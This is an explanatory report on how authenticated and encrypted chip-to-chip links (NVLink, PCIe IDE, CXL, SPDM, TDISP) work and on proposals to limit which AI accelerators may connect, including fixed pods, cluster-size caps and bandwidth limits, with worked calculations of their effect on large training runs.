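# Using authenticated and encrypted chip-to-chip links to restrict which AI chips can work together

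## What are chip-to-chip links, and what does it mean to secure one?

Chip-to-chip links carry data between processors, either within one computer or between computers in the same room. In AI data centres, they connect accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). On a secured link, each device checks the identity of the other, and the two encrypt their traffic so that nobody in between can read or alter it. Chip makers added these features for customers who rent computers and do not want the owner to see their data. Some AI governance researchers want to use them to let chips exchange data at full speed only with peers that a rule permits, so that nobody can assemble a very large AI system without permission. It is not clear that features built to protect customers' data can also enforce such a rule.

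### Why training needs so many connected chips

AI chips need links partly because the largest models don't fit in one chip's memory. According to NVIDIA's specifications, each GPU in the Vera Rubin NVL72, its current rack of 72 GPUs, has 288 GB of memory. The same page uses the example of a model with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. At two bytes each, those parameters take up 20 TB, enough to fill about 70 of the GPUs before storing anything else that training needs. Engineers therefore put different layers, or slices of one layer, on different chips, and each chip has to send its results to others before they can continue. Many recent models are also "mixtures of experts", in which each fragment of text passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. When the experts are spread over the rack, almost any GPU may need to send data to any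 other at any time.

The other reason is that one copy of the model would take far too long to work through the training text, so developers run many copies in parallel on different portions of it. At each step, every copy computes its own gradient, a list of how much each parameter should change. The chips average these gradients and apply the same change to every copy, because otherwise the copies would become different models. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that a frontier developer trains on more than 100,000 of NVIDIA's older H100 GPUs. They call high-bandwidth communication between the chips a key requirement, and therefore see the links as a place where a regulator could intervene.

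### The links and their speeds

PCI Express (PCIe) is the general-purpose connection inside a server. It joins the central processor (CPU) to GPUs, network cards and storage drives. Compute Express Link (CXL) builds on PCIe and adds memory coherency. This keeps the CPU's memory consistent with the memory on attached devices, so the CPU and devices can share memory with less work for software (CXL Consortium, *About CXL*). The newest version, CXL 4.0, has the same signalling rate as PCIe 7.0 (Benavides and Wagh, 2025, *Introducing Compute Express Link (CXL) 4.0*).

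NVLink is NVIDIA's scale-up link, a very fast connection that lets the GPUs in one server or rack work almost as one machine. Each NVLink connects two chips, so NVIDIA uses NVLink switches to let every GPU in a rack reach every other one at full speed, according to NVIDIA's page on the technology. A variant called NVLink-C2C joins GPUs to the CPU beside them. Beyond the rack, traffic goes over the data-centre network, which uses InfiniBand or Ethernet and can span a whole building. Electronic Design's *The Bandwidth Arms Race* compares the generations of PCIe.

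| Link | What it connects | Bandwidth, both directions added | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe 6, 16 lanes | CPU to GPUs, network cards, storage | about 256 GB/s | Electronic Design |
| PCIe 7, 16 lanes | the same | about 512 GB/s | Electronic Design |
| CXL 4.0, 16 lanes | CPU to accelerators and extra memory | about 512 GB/s, from the PCIe 7 rate | Benavides and Wagh |
| NVLink-C2C | one Vera CPU to two Rubin GPUs | 1.8 TB/s | NVIDIA |
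| NVLink 5 | Blackwell GPUs, the previous generation | 1.8 TB/s per GPU | NVIDIA |
| NVLink 6 | Rubin GPUs, the current generation | 3 TB/s per GPU | NVIDIA |
| NVLink 6 with switches | all 72 GPUs in a rack | 216 TB/s in total | NVIDIA |
| Data-centre network | racks to one another | 0.45 TB/s per GPU | NVIDIA |

Many pages still give 3.6 TB/s for NVLink 6. According to *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, from the Hungarian news site PCWPlus, NVIDIA lowered that figure in autumn 2026 and also lowered the rack total from 260 TB/s.

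If the 20 TB model is spread over one rack, each GPU holds about 278 GB. A Rubin GPU takes roughly 0.2 seconds to send that much data in one direction over NVLink, 1.2 seconds over the data-centre network and 2.2 seconds over PCIe 6. A training run repeats such exchanges many times, so a GPU without NVLink is much less useful for large models, though it retains some use because it can still send data over the slower routes.

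### One encrypted message

The standard cipher on these links is AES-GCM, which the US standards institute NIST specifies. Both ends of the link hold the same key, a secret number that nobody else has. CryptoSys' *AES-GCM authenticated encryption* lists the cipher's four inputs: the key, an initialization vector (IV), the message, and optional extra data that travels unencrypted, such as an address that a switch has to read. The cipher produces a ciphertext of exactly the same length as the message and a short authentication tag.

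For example, a sender might want to encrypt the one-byte message 01100001 when the IV, a 96-bit number, is currently 5. The sender appends a block number to the IV and encrypts the result with the key. This produces a random-looking string of bits, which might begin 11010110. The sender then compares the message and the string bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, to get the ciphertext, 10110111. The receiver has the same key and IV, so it can produce the same string and compare it with the ciphertext in the same way to recover 01100001. To an eavesdropper without the key, 10110111 could stand for any byte.

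This kind of secrecy does not protect against tampering. If an attacker flips the leftmost bit of the ciphertext, the leftmost bit of the decrypted message flips too, and the attacker can do this without reading the message. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) call it highly improbable that such a change would have a determinable outcome. This understates the risk, because the attacker chooses exactly which bits change. They are right that the errors could go unnoticed, and one flipped bit in a gradient can turn an increase into a decrease.

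The tag closes this hole. From the key K the sender derives a second secret, H, and uses it to boil the ciphertext C and the unencrypted extra data A down to one short number. The sender then masks that number with another random-looking string, E, made from the key and the IV:

T = GHASH(H, A, C) ⊕ E(K, IV)

Here GHASH is the boiling-down step and ⊕ is the same bit-by-bit comparison as before. The receiver recalculates T from what arrived. If one bit of the ciphertext or the extra data has changed, the result will not match the tag that came with the message, and the receiver rejects the message.

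GCM's protections depend on never using the same IV twice with one key. Two messages encrypted under the same key and IV share the same random-looking string, so XORing their ciphertexts cancels it out and reveals how the messages differ. The masks on the two tags cancel in the same way, leaving an equation in H. An attacker who solves it can forge valid tags for any message, as Packt's *GCM security* explains. NIST therefore requires the chance of a repeat to be at most 1 in 2^32.

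Only a counter can meet that requirement for long on a fast link. Suppose one key protects 1.5 TB/s of traffic in 256-byte messages, or about six billion messages a second. Random IVs would reach NIST's limit in roughly one second. A 96-bit counter that goes up by one with each message would take about 400 billion years to repeat. The realistic danger is that a restart resets the counter, so the old key must not survive the restart. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that resetting the GPU destroys the keys in NVIDIA's design.

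The counter also prevents replay, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. The recorded message has a valid tag, so the check described so far would accept it. But in NVIDIA's scheme, the receiver ignores any IV sent with a message and uses its own count. If an attacker resends message 5 after the receiver has moved on to 6, the receiver computes a different tag and decryption fails.

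### Which chip is at the other end?

Nertney and Mandakolathur loosely call the tag a digital signature, which could mislead readers. Both ends hold the same key, so either could have made any given tag. A valid tag shows that the sender has the key, but not which physical chip the sender is.

The link's security then depends on how the two ends got the key. They usually use a method called Diffie–Hellman to agree on a temporary key, called a session key. Each end picks a secret random number, computes a public number from it, and sends only the public number. Each then combines its own secret number with the other's public number, which gives both ends the same key. An eavesdropper who sees both public numbers cannot feasibly work out the key. But Diffie–Hellman alone doesn't verify who is at the other end, so an attacker between the two ends can agree on a separate key with each and read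 all the traffic while passing it along.

Public-key signatures stop the impostor. A device holds a private key that never leaves it, and anyone may have the matching public key. Only the private key can produce a signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. If each device signs its half of the Diffie–Hellman exchange, the impostor cannot pass as either device, provided that each side knows which public key belongs to the real one. Each side can learn this from a device certificate, which is a statement, signed by the chip's maker, that a certain public key belongs to a certain physical chip. The maker's signing key may have its own certificate, and so on up a chain that ends in a key the checking party already trusts.

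Every other check depends on the root of trust, the part of the chip that the maker fixes at manufacture. In NVIDIA's GPUs, it includes a key fused into the silicon. It works with secure boot, which lets the GPU run only firmware (the chip's built-in control software) that NVIDIA has signed.

A genuine chip can still be running old firmware with a known vulnerability, or have its protections switched off. Attestation can detect either problem. The device measures its firmware and settings and signs the measurements with its private key, and a verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values it expects. The SPDM standard defines the messages that components exchange to do this. Attestation depends on the private key staying on the device. O'Gara and colleagues discuss this risk for chips that report their location, where an owner who could read the key and load it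 onto another chip could answer challenges from the wrong place. A copied key would also let another chip impersonate the original to a neighbouring GPU.

### Confidential computing and its adversary

Encryption has long protected data on disks and across networks, but a processor has to decrypt data to work on it, and whoever administers the machine could then read it in memory. Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data in use from the machine's own operator. For example, a hospital can rent a GPU from a cloud company and process patient records inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the cloud company cannot read. Intel and AMD processors provide this isolation on the CPU side. NVIDIA extended it to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, by encrypting data passing between the CPU and GPU. Its Blackwell generation also encrypts NVLink traffic.

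The adversary in this design is the operator, who has the administrator's password, controls the software that runs the virtual machines, and has access to the building. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the GPUs should withstand threats that include software attacks, replay and "basic physical attacks", such as a probe on the PCIe connector that records everything passing over it. They exclude sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. Excluding denial of service is reasonable for a cloud customer, because an operator can always shut the machines down but learns nothing about the patients by doing so.

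When the goal is to limit which chips can connect, the adversary is still the operator, but its position is very different. It may now own the chips, the data and the model, and want all of its chips connected. The hospital checked the attestation report to protect its records, and would have taken them elsewhere if the check had failed. If the operator and the user are the same company, nobody in the data centre has a reason to insist on the check.

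### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication establishes who someone is, and authorisation determines whether they are allowed in. A doorman at a private party authenticates a guest by checking that her passport is genuine and that the photograph matches her. He then checks the guest list to see whether she is authorised to enter. Without a list, he would admit anyone who passed the passport check.

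A device certificate identifies a chip but doesn't show which other chips it may connect to. A smuggled GPU carries the same kind of certificate as a GPU in a licensed data centre, since both came out of the same factory, so the two can authenticate each other and agree on a session key. Keeping them apart requires a list of permitted connections and a way for the chips to check it that the operator cannot disable or alter. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues sketch, each chip would validate its peers' cryptographic identities before exchanging data, and only a trusted body such as a regulator could raise the number of peers allowed. They also suggest encrypting all traffic that leaves a chip and rationing the keys that decrypt it.

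The same cipher that keeps outsiders from reading a link can also keep an unapproved chip from joining it. A chip without the session key cannot decrypt what it receives, and everything it sends fails the authentication tag check, so for practical purposes it is not on the link. But AES-GCM works the same way no matter who hands out the keys, so it does not restrict an operator who can give a key to any chip.

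## Which rules on permitted peers have been proposed?

Proposals for limiting which chips can work together differ mainly in who picks the group and who can change it afterwards. Later proposals build on the idea of a fixed set of chips, which originated in US export controls. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its limits on selling AI chips abroad in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and asked for public comments. CNAS, a Washington think tank, took the request as a sign that the government was interested in controls built into chips (*Secure, Governable Chips*, 2024). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) traces one specific proposal to that request. Under this proposal, chips would communicate at less than 1 GB/s with anything outside a pre-authorised group, or "pod".

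### The fixed set

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed the fixed set in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (January 2024). The paper's purpose is to develop technical solutions that would exempt products from export categories 3A090 and 4A090, which cover advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. A government worried about foreign supercomputers has less reason to block the sale of chips that cannot be linked into a supercomputer.

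Under this rule, the supplier assembles some chips into a pod and authorises each of them to connect at high speed only to the others. They can still send data to chips outside the pod, but very slowly. At 1 GB/s, a Rubin GPU would need more than four and a half minutes to send the 278 GB that it can send over NVLink in 0.2 seconds. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues add that each chip should test for altered firmware or extra chips in the pod, and stop working if it finds either.

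The customer still gets full speed inside the pod. *What role can compute play in AI governance*, from LCFI, a Cambridge research centre, lists "physical limits on chip-chip networking" among the options for governing AI hardware. If such a limit slowed a chip's ports, the chip would be slow with every peer, including those that a rule permits.

CNAS instead preferred an operating licence that the maker or a regulator would renew periodically, with the chip stopping if the licence lapsed. This would let a government disable a smuggled chip years after the sale, which a fixed set does not allow because a smuggled pod works as well as a legal one. However, a fixed set needs no contact with the authorities once the customer has the chips, and it does not give a foreign government the power to switch them off.

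A pod that nobody can change is also impractical to maintain, because chips in large clusters fail regularly. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether a pod's membership can be updated securely so that its owner can replace broken hardware. Any such update would have to remove the old chip as well as admit the new one. Otherwise an owner could report a working chip as broken and keep using it alongside its replacement, adding one chip to the pod each time.

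*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a later US policy proposal, also includes fixed sets. The government would certify some chips as "High Security" and extend export controls to the rest, and selling chips in fixed sets is one way a maker could meet the standard. Makers would gain less than under RAND's version, because certification would spare them the new controls but leave all the existing ones in place.

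### A maximum cluster size

In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) adapted the fixed set so that the operator could choose the group. In their design, a tamper-proof case holds each accelerator and a secure processor. Everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through the processor, which can encrypt outgoing data so that only particular chips can read it. The processor is programmable and could enforce many rules, one of the simplest being a maximum cluster size.

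By default, a chip would exchange data with all other chips very slowly. To make several chips work together, an operator would instruct them to form a cluster. The chips would check with one another that they all have the same list of members, and that the members' total computing power is not over a threshold. The cluster would form only if both checks succeed, and its members could then exchange data at full speed.

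The lists have to match because a limit on the length of each chip's own list would be easy to evade. If the rule allowed clusters of two, chip A could list A and B, chip B could list B and C, and chip C could list C and D. Each list would be within the limit, yet data could travel at full speed from A to D, and the operator could extend the chain to any length.

The threshold is in operations per second, so a maker cannot avoid it by building faster chips. But a constant threshold allows fewer chips with each new generation. If 64 of today's chips just fit under it, only six chips that are ten times faster would fit. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which calls for hard limits on advanced AI, acknowledges that its own hardware controls would also cover smaller and smaller clusters over time, and perhaps even single GPUs.

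Petrie and colleagues allow some exceptions to the limit on outside traffic. An operator needs to back up a model in case the cluster fails, so data may leave at full speed if only the same cluster can decrypt it. The limit could apply to average traffic over several days, so that an operator could load data quickly at the start of a job and collect the results quickly at the end. A regulator could also sign a particular workload, such as running a model that it knows to be safe, and the chips would remove the limits for that workload.

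They do not discuss how often a chip may change clusters, and the rule could fail without a limit on this. A GPU might leave one cluster with 80 GB of data in its memory and join another a second later. It would then have carried data between them at 80 GB/s without sending anything over a restricted link. To prevent this, a chip would have to either erase its memory or wait a long time before joining a new cluster.

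This rule has almost the opposite purpose to the fixed set. It would exempt labs that accept the cluster limit from the stricter rules that Petrie and colleagues have in mind for large training runs, such as limits on total computation or compulsory safety tests. To check compliance with those rules, the secure processor needs a description of the work in a form it can analyse, and providing one would be a nuisance for a university lab with a few dozen chips.

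The exemption also protects owners from governments. In this design, chips might stop working unless their owners install new firmware about every three months, and an agreed number of parties would have to sign each update. These required updates could impose increasingly intrusive rules on owners. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest that owners should always be able to return to a permanently approved version that only limits cluster size.

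They offer two ways to choose the threshold. A regulator could start from the size of training run it considers dangerous, and set the limit low enough that nobody could complete such a run by combining many exempt clusters. Or it could start from the size of cluster that anyone can already build from chips without the mechanism, since limiting new chips to smaller clusters would achieve little. Frontier developers already have huge clusters of chips without the mechanism, so a low threshold on new chips would not prevent large runs until the old ones wear out or fall far behind in performance. A low threshold could have more effect in a country that has few unrestricted chips.

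### The adjustable cap

O'Gara and colleagues describe the adjustable cap as a looser alternative to the fixed set. The operator may connect any chips, up to a number that depends on its authorisation from a regulator. The chips check the cap periodically, and if the regulator has lowered it, they restrict or shut down their connections. A government could use this to respond when a company loses its licence, or when smaller clusters become powerful enough to worry about.

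The paper describes the cap in one place as a limit on the total number of connected chips, or on the total bandwidth between them, and in another as a limit on how many peers each chip may have. The per-chip limit would not work, so the cap has to apply to the whole cluster. Chips can average their gradients in a ring, in which each chip receives numbers from one neighbour, adds its own and passes the result to the next. Every chip in the ring has just two peers, so even a cap of two peers per chip would allow a ring of 100,000 chips.

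It is difficult to count all the chips in a cluster from inside it. As O'Gara and colleagues point out, a server's CPU can detect the devices in its own server but may have no information about the rest of the cluster, and a network switch can detect only what is plugged into it. Management software covers the whole cluster, but the operator runs it and could make it report a smaller one. The matching lists in Petrie and colleagues' rule are one solution, because every chip then gets the complete membership list directly from the other chips. Another is to have whoever hands out the encryption keys count the chips.

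*Keep the Future Human* goes further and would let two chips communicate only with a governor's explicit permission. The permission could require signatures from several governors, so that no single governor had control. If each pair of chips needed its own permission, a cluster of 64 chips would need 2,016 permissions and a cluster of 100,000 would need about five billion, so in practice a governor would probably have to approve whole groups at once.

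| Rule | What each chip must know | What can change later | Who approves the change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | which chips are in its pod | nothing, unless there is a secure way to replace broken chips | nobody | O'Gara and colleagues |
| Maximum cluster size | the agreed members, their total computing power and the threshold | the members, and the threshold through new firmware | the operator for members, an agreed number of parties for firmware | Petrie and colleagues |
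| Adjustable cap | the identity of each peer, the size of the cluster and the current cap | the members and the cap | the operator for members, a regulator or other trusted body for the cap | O'Gara and colleagues |
| Permission for each pair | whether it has permission for this peer | any permission | one governor, or several together | *Keep the Future Human* |

Rules that can change are more useful to a regulator but also riskier. A fixed set of permitted peers has no key that an attacker could steal to enlarge it. With an adjustable cap, an attacker who stole the regulator's key could raise the limit on every chip that accepts it. O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can change the limits on a finished chip without giving moderately resourced attackers an easy means of attack.

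### From refusing peers to reporting them

In 2025 several reports put more weight on proving how people use chips and less on blocking connections. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) made enforcement optional. An owner could use the secure processor only to prove claims to others, such as that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train. Where the processor did enforce rules, anyone from the owner alone to a group of states might set them. The report kept a maximum cluster size as a baseline rule. The new version also allowed several accelerators to share one case and one processor. This should make a cluster limit easier to enforce, because the processor would only have to control traffic between cases.

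*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) examines how to check whether countries keep to agreements on AI. It treats hardware mechanisms as one of several tools, alongside human inspectors and controls on personnel, and concludes that many agreements appear verifiable without speculative technology. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) keeps the fixed set of permitted peers but has people do much of the work. National or international regulators would limit bandwidth or cluster size, then rely on audits, surveillance cameras, cable inspections, tamper-resistant enclosures and the chips' own communication logs.

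Inspections could start sooner than any rule that needs new chips. Ansari rates limits inside the chip as speculative, the lowest of four grades, but thinks limits on cluster size imposed from outside the chip are feasible in the near term. But an inspector finds an extra cable only after someone has plugged it in, and by then the training run may be over. Detecting violations late may be good enough between governments that can punish each other. Petrie and colleagues argue that automatic enforcement would help most against terrorist groups that do not care about punishment and states powerful enough to resist it.

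### A worked example with 64 chips

Suppose that a rule limits each group to 64 chips, and that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a realistic rate for an H100 in training. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so in that time one group performs

64 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 2 × 10^23 operations.

In 2023, US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The government revoked the order in January 2025, but the number is still a useful marker for a very large run. Finishing such a run in 90 days takes about 500 of these groups, or 32,000 chips. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, which about 50 groups could reach in the same time.

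A limit on group size does not stop a company from buying 500 groups. One group would need more than 120 years to perform 10^26 operations, but 500 groups that cooperated perfectly would need 90 days. The rule's effectiveness therefore depends on how slowly the groups have to exchange data. Executive Order 14110 accounted for this when it told cloud companies to report large clusters, counting only those that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and 100 Gbit/s (12.5 GB/s) of network bandwidth.

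To see how much the limit matters, suppose each group trains its own copy of a model with 200 billion parameters, which fits in the memory of 64 H100s. At each step, a group processes 128,000 tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the computation lasts about six seconds. All 500 groups then average their gradients. At two bytes per parameter, a gradient is 400 GB, and with the usual methods each group sends about 800 GB, half to add up the gradients and half to distribute the result.

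The effect of a 1 GB/s limit on outside traffic depends on whether it applies to each chip or to the whole group:

- If each chip may send 1 GB/s, the group's 64 chips can share the work and send the 800 GB in 12.5 seconds. A step takes about 18 seconds where it used to take six, and the 90-day run takes about nine months.
- If the whole group may send only 1 GB/s, the transfer takes 800 seconds. The run then takes about 33 years.

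The first version would be a serious burden for a developer, but a determined one could tolerate it. The second would make this kind of training impossible. Ansari reports a limit of less than 1 GB/s outside a pod, which could mean either version. The developer could also shorten both times by averaging less often or compressing the gradients. These methods are improving, so a limit that works now may later be too high.

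A limit on the whole group could still be an average, as Petrie and colleagues suggest. An average of 1 GB/s over three days would let the group send about 259 TB as fast as its network allowed, which is plenty for moving models and results. The training run in the example would use up that allowance after 324 steps, or a little over half an hour.

The bandwidth limit also has to cover every route out of the group. If it applied only to NVLink, data could go over PCIe to the CPU and from there to chips in other groups. But ordinary scientific computing uses the same routes, and Ansari found no published analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training while still allowing that work.

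## How do PCIe and CXL devices prove their identity and encrypt traffic?

On a PCIe link, a server's processor can check an accelerator's identity and firmware, then encrypt the traffic between them. The accelerator usually doesn't check the processor in return, and the standard procedure has no step for two accelerators to check each other. This is a problem for restricting which chips can work together, because a chip can only refuse a particular peer if it can identify that peer.

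The procedure combines three standards. SPDM, from the industry body DMTF, defines the messages a device uses to prove its identity, report its firmware and agree on a session key. IDE encrypts PCIe packets in hardware. TDISP defines how a confidential virtual machine admits a device. IDE and TDISP come from PCI-SIG, the consortium behind PCIe, but a device can comply with the PCIe standard without supporting either.

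The operator's hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, starts most of the steps but has no access to the keys, which a *host security manager* handles. In *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'*, the request that brought this procedure into the Linux kernel, Dan Williams writes that the manager on AMD processors is firmware in a separate coprocessor. On Intel and Arm processors, it is software in a protected mode of the main processor. The accelerator has a matching *device security manager*. The hypervisor carries messages between the two managers but cannot read the encrypted ones.

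### From power-on to a private channel

When a server is switched on, the accelerator starts from its root of trust, which checks and measures the firmware. Intel's *TEE-IO Device Guide* (2023) advises device makers to install the device certificate in the factory. Some devices also generate a second certificate at every start, which includes a hash or version number of the firmware then running.

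The hypervisor reads the accelerator's configuration registers and finds a mailbox called Data Object Exchange (DOE). It consists of a few registers through which the two sides can pass messages before they have any keys, and the device has to answer within one second. In Intel's *TDX Connect Architecture Specification* (2025), which describes the procedure on Intel processors, the host security manager then works through these steps:

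1. It asks which versions of SPDM the device supports, and the two agree on algorithms.
2. It collects the device's certificate chain and checks the signatures in it.
3. It starts a Diffie–Hellman exchange. The device signs its reply, and the signature covers a random number that the host has just sent.
4. Both sides confirm that they have the same session key. From here on, AES-GCM with a 256-bit key protects their messages.
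5. It requests the device's measurements, which the device signs.
6. It asks which version of TDISP the device supports.

The device proves its identity by signing the random number in the third step. An impostor could copy a genuine accelerator's certificate, which is public, or record one of its old replies, but neither would let it sign a new number. SPDM also has a separate challenge message for checking a device without opening a session. Intel's host does not need it, because the signed key exchange already verifies the device.

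The device signs its measurements even though they already travel through an encrypted session. According to Intel's specification, this is because in some devices the root of trust takes the measurements, but less trusted firmware runs the session. An attacker who took over that firmware could send false measurements through a valid session, but could not forge the root of trust's signature on them.

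Measurements can also go out of date, because some accelerators can install new firmware without ending the session. The old report then describes firmware that is no longer running. The hospital's virtual machine can send its own random number and ask the device to sign that number together with new measurements, which shows that the report is fresh. The host can also forbid firmware updates while a virtual machine is using the device.

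### Keys for the link

The SPDM session runs in software and sends its messages through the mailbox, which is far too slow for the accelerator's ordinary traffic. IDE therefore encrypts packets in hardware, with separate keys.

The host security manager generates these keys at random instead of having the two ends negotiate them. It writes one copy into the processor's PCIe port and sends the other to the device through the SPDM session, using a protocol called IDE key management (IDE_KM). Each message that delivers a key contains a 256-bit key and 64 bits of initialization vector, according to CHIPS Alliance's *IDE_KM*, the documentation for an open-source security design that chip makers can build into their chips.

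An encrypted connection, which the standard calls a stream, needs six keys because each of PCIe's three kinds of packet (writes, reads and replies) has its own key and counter in each direction. Packets of one kind may overtake packets of another, so if all three kinds shared a counter, overtaking would put the two ends out of step and genuine packets would fail the tag check.

Once both ends have the keys, the host sends a "go" message and switches encryption on. The device has ten milliseconds to be ready. To change keys later without stopping traffic, the host loads a spare set at both ends and then switches to it. There is little need to change keys to avoid repeating a counter value, since even a 64-bit counter would take more than a thousand years to repeat on a PCIe 6 link.

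The operator cannot easily choose these keys. Williams writes that all but one of the processor architectures give an operating system no published way to set keys in the processor's port, so an operator who runs ordinary Linux has to ask the host security manager to set them. This arrangement is promising for a rule on permitted peers, because firmware that the operator did not write already provides the keys. But the procedure does not require that firmware to withhold keys from a genuine device.

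### One hop or end to end

Large servers often have PCIe switches between the processor and the accelerators, and IDE can encrypt traffic through them in two ways. *Link IDE* protects a single hop, so a switch decrypts each packet and encrypts it again for the next hop, which lets it read everything. *Selective IDE* protects traffic from end to end. The switch forwards each encrypted packet unchanged and never has the key.

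Selective IDE suits a cloud customer better than link IDE because the customer doesn't have to trust the switch, and Intel's design for confidential virtual machines uses only selective IDE. With link IDE, two devices that expect a direct connection will fail to set up a secure link if someone has put a malicious switch between them, as Richard Solomon (2023) points out in *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*. This could help a regulator detect changes in the wiring, but only if the devices require an encrypted link, which ordinary PCIe devices do not.

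IDE authenticates both the header and the data in each packet but normally encrypts only the data, so that switches can read the address. Someone with a probe on the link can still see which addresses the accelerator uses, how much data it moves and when. PCIe 6.0 added an option that encrypts part of the header and leaves readable only the fields that switches need.

A device may accept unencrypted configuration requests because the hypervisor still has to manage the hardware. The device security manager monitors for changes that would weaken the device's protection and stops the protected work if it detects one.

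IDE also adds a T bit to each packet to mark traffic from a confidential virtual machine or a device working for one. One stream can carry both confidential and ordinary traffic, so encryption alone does not show that a packet is allowed to enter protected memory. Because the tag covers the T bit, an attacker cannot set it in transit.

### When a check fails

If a packet fails the tag check, the accelerator discards it and everything that follows it on the same stream. The stream then enters the standard's *insecure* state. The Linux kernel's *PCI Trusted Execution Environment Security Manager (TSM)* documentation compares this to the link going down.

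A missing packet has the same effect, because the counters at the two ends no longer match. Anyone with physical access to the cable can therefore stop the traffic. Like NVIDIA's design, the standard is not meant to prevent this.

How the link recovers depends on the type of IDE. With Selective IDE, the host can usually remove the affected virtual machine's access, set up the stream again and carry on. With Link IDE, the device rejects every packet it receives, including requests to fix the problem, so the host has to reset it.

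According to Intel's device guide, the accelerator only has to stop work immediately. It doesn't have to warn the virtual machine, because an attacker in the middle could block or delay the warning. A virtual machine that tries to read from the accelerator usually gets a string of ones, and can then ask for the accelerator's state to find out what happened.

### How CXL differs

A CXL link carries three kinds of traffic. CXL.io is essentially PCIe and uses PCIe's version of IDE. CXL.cache and CXL.mem are for shared memory. A processor may have to wait for each response from that memory, so even a short encryption delay is a problem, and the CXL standard gives these two a separate version of IDE.

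CXL's link encryption covers the fixed-size blocks sent over the wire, including the addresses inside them, so an eavesdropper learns less than on PCIe. But the encryption only covers one hop, because a CXL switch has to decrypt the blocks to read the addresses. Anyone who uses a switch has to trust it with the data.

CXL also lets the two ends choose when to check the tag. In *containment mode*, the receiver holds the data back until the check succeeds. In *skid mode*, it uses the data immediately and checks a moment later, which saves time but means it may already have acted on a forged message by the time the check fails. The choice would matter little for a rule on permitted peers, because a chip without the key might get a few blocks of noise accepted but could not exchange useful data.

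The host still authenticates the device with SPDM and sends the keys through that session. Solomon wrote in January 2023 that TDISP applied equally to CXL devices and that the CXL Consortium was working on additions. CXL 3.1, released later that year, added a security protocol for memory attached over CXL. Intel's 2023 guide describes a host that supports PCIe's encryption but not CXL's.

### Admitting the device

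Even with an encrypted link, the accelerator needs TDISP to read and write a confidential virtual machine's protected memory directly. Without TDISP, the virtual machine treats every PCIe device as untrusted, so it copies the hospital's data in encrypted form to unprotected memory, where the accelerator reads it.

TDISP works with *device interfaces*. An interface can be a whole accelerator or a slice of one, so several customers can share a chip. All the interfaces on a chip use the same SPDM session and usually the same encrypted stream. Each is in one of four states:

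- **Unlocked** is the default. The hypervisor can configure the interface freely, and ordinary virtual machines can use it without encryption. A confidential virtual machine should not give it any secrets.
- **Locked** means that the settings are final. The hypervisor asks for the lock, the host security manager sends the request, and the device checks that its configuration is safe.
- **Running** means that the virtual machine has accepted the interface, which can now use protected memory.
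- **Error** follows any security problem, such as a failed integrity check, a changed setting, a reset or the end of the SPDM session. The interface stops all access to protected memory and must not reveal the customer's data.

The customer decides whether to trust the accelerator after it is *locked* and before it is *running*. The hypervisor gives the hospital's virtual machine the accelerator's certificates, its signed measurements and a report on the locked settings. The hypervisor might have altered these documents, so the virtual machine computes a hash of each and asks the host security manager to compare it with a hash the manager recorded earlier.

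The virtual machine then applies its own policy, which might require a certificate that traces back to NVIDIA and measurements that match the maker's latest published list. The hypervisor has already prepared the accelerator's access to protected memory, but this access stays inactive until the virtual machine accepts the accelerator. If the virtual machine rejects it, the accelerator can't read the hospital's data.

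| Step | Who starts it | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Open the SPDM session | hypervisor | host security manager, if a signature is wrong |
| Set the encryption keys | hypervisor, though the host security manager picks the keys | device, if they arrive through a different session from earlier keys |
| Lock the settings | hypervisor, often at the virtual machine's request | device, if the settings are unsafe |
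| Accept the device | customer's virtual machine | customer's virtual machine |
| Start running | customer's virtual machine | device, if it has detected a problem |
| Remove the device | hypervisor or customer's virtual machine | nobody |

The device can refuse for technical reasons, such as a changed setting, but only the customer's virtual machine decides whether this particular accelerator is acceptable. A company that uses its own chips writes that policy itself, so it can accept any accelerator or skip the procedure. An unlocked accelerator works at full speed over an unencrypted link, so by default it works with any device. A rule on permitted peers would require chips that, by default, refuse to work with other devices.

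### Does the device check the host?

In SPDM, the requester sends requests and the responder answers them. The host is normally the requester and the device the responder, so the host can verify the device's identity, but the device gets no proof of the host's identity. A stolen GPU installed in another server will therefore respond to that server's requests as it did to the original host's.

SPDM has an option called mutual authentication, in which the requester also presents a certificate and signs the exchange. Solomon describes the procedure as authenticating both parties, which the standard allows. However, Intel's 2023 guide states that Intel's host does not support mutual authentication and that devices must not request it. The sequence in Intel's 2025 specification also has no step for it.

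The guide's practical reason is that a host security manager may be software, and it is hard to give software a certificate and a private key that nobody can copy. The guide suggests that the host could instead present a certificate based on the processor's own attestation. Alternatively, the host could check the device first, as usual, and the device could then check the processor, its security manager and the virtual machine. Neither method is part of the standard, so a chip maker would have to arrange it with the processor makers.

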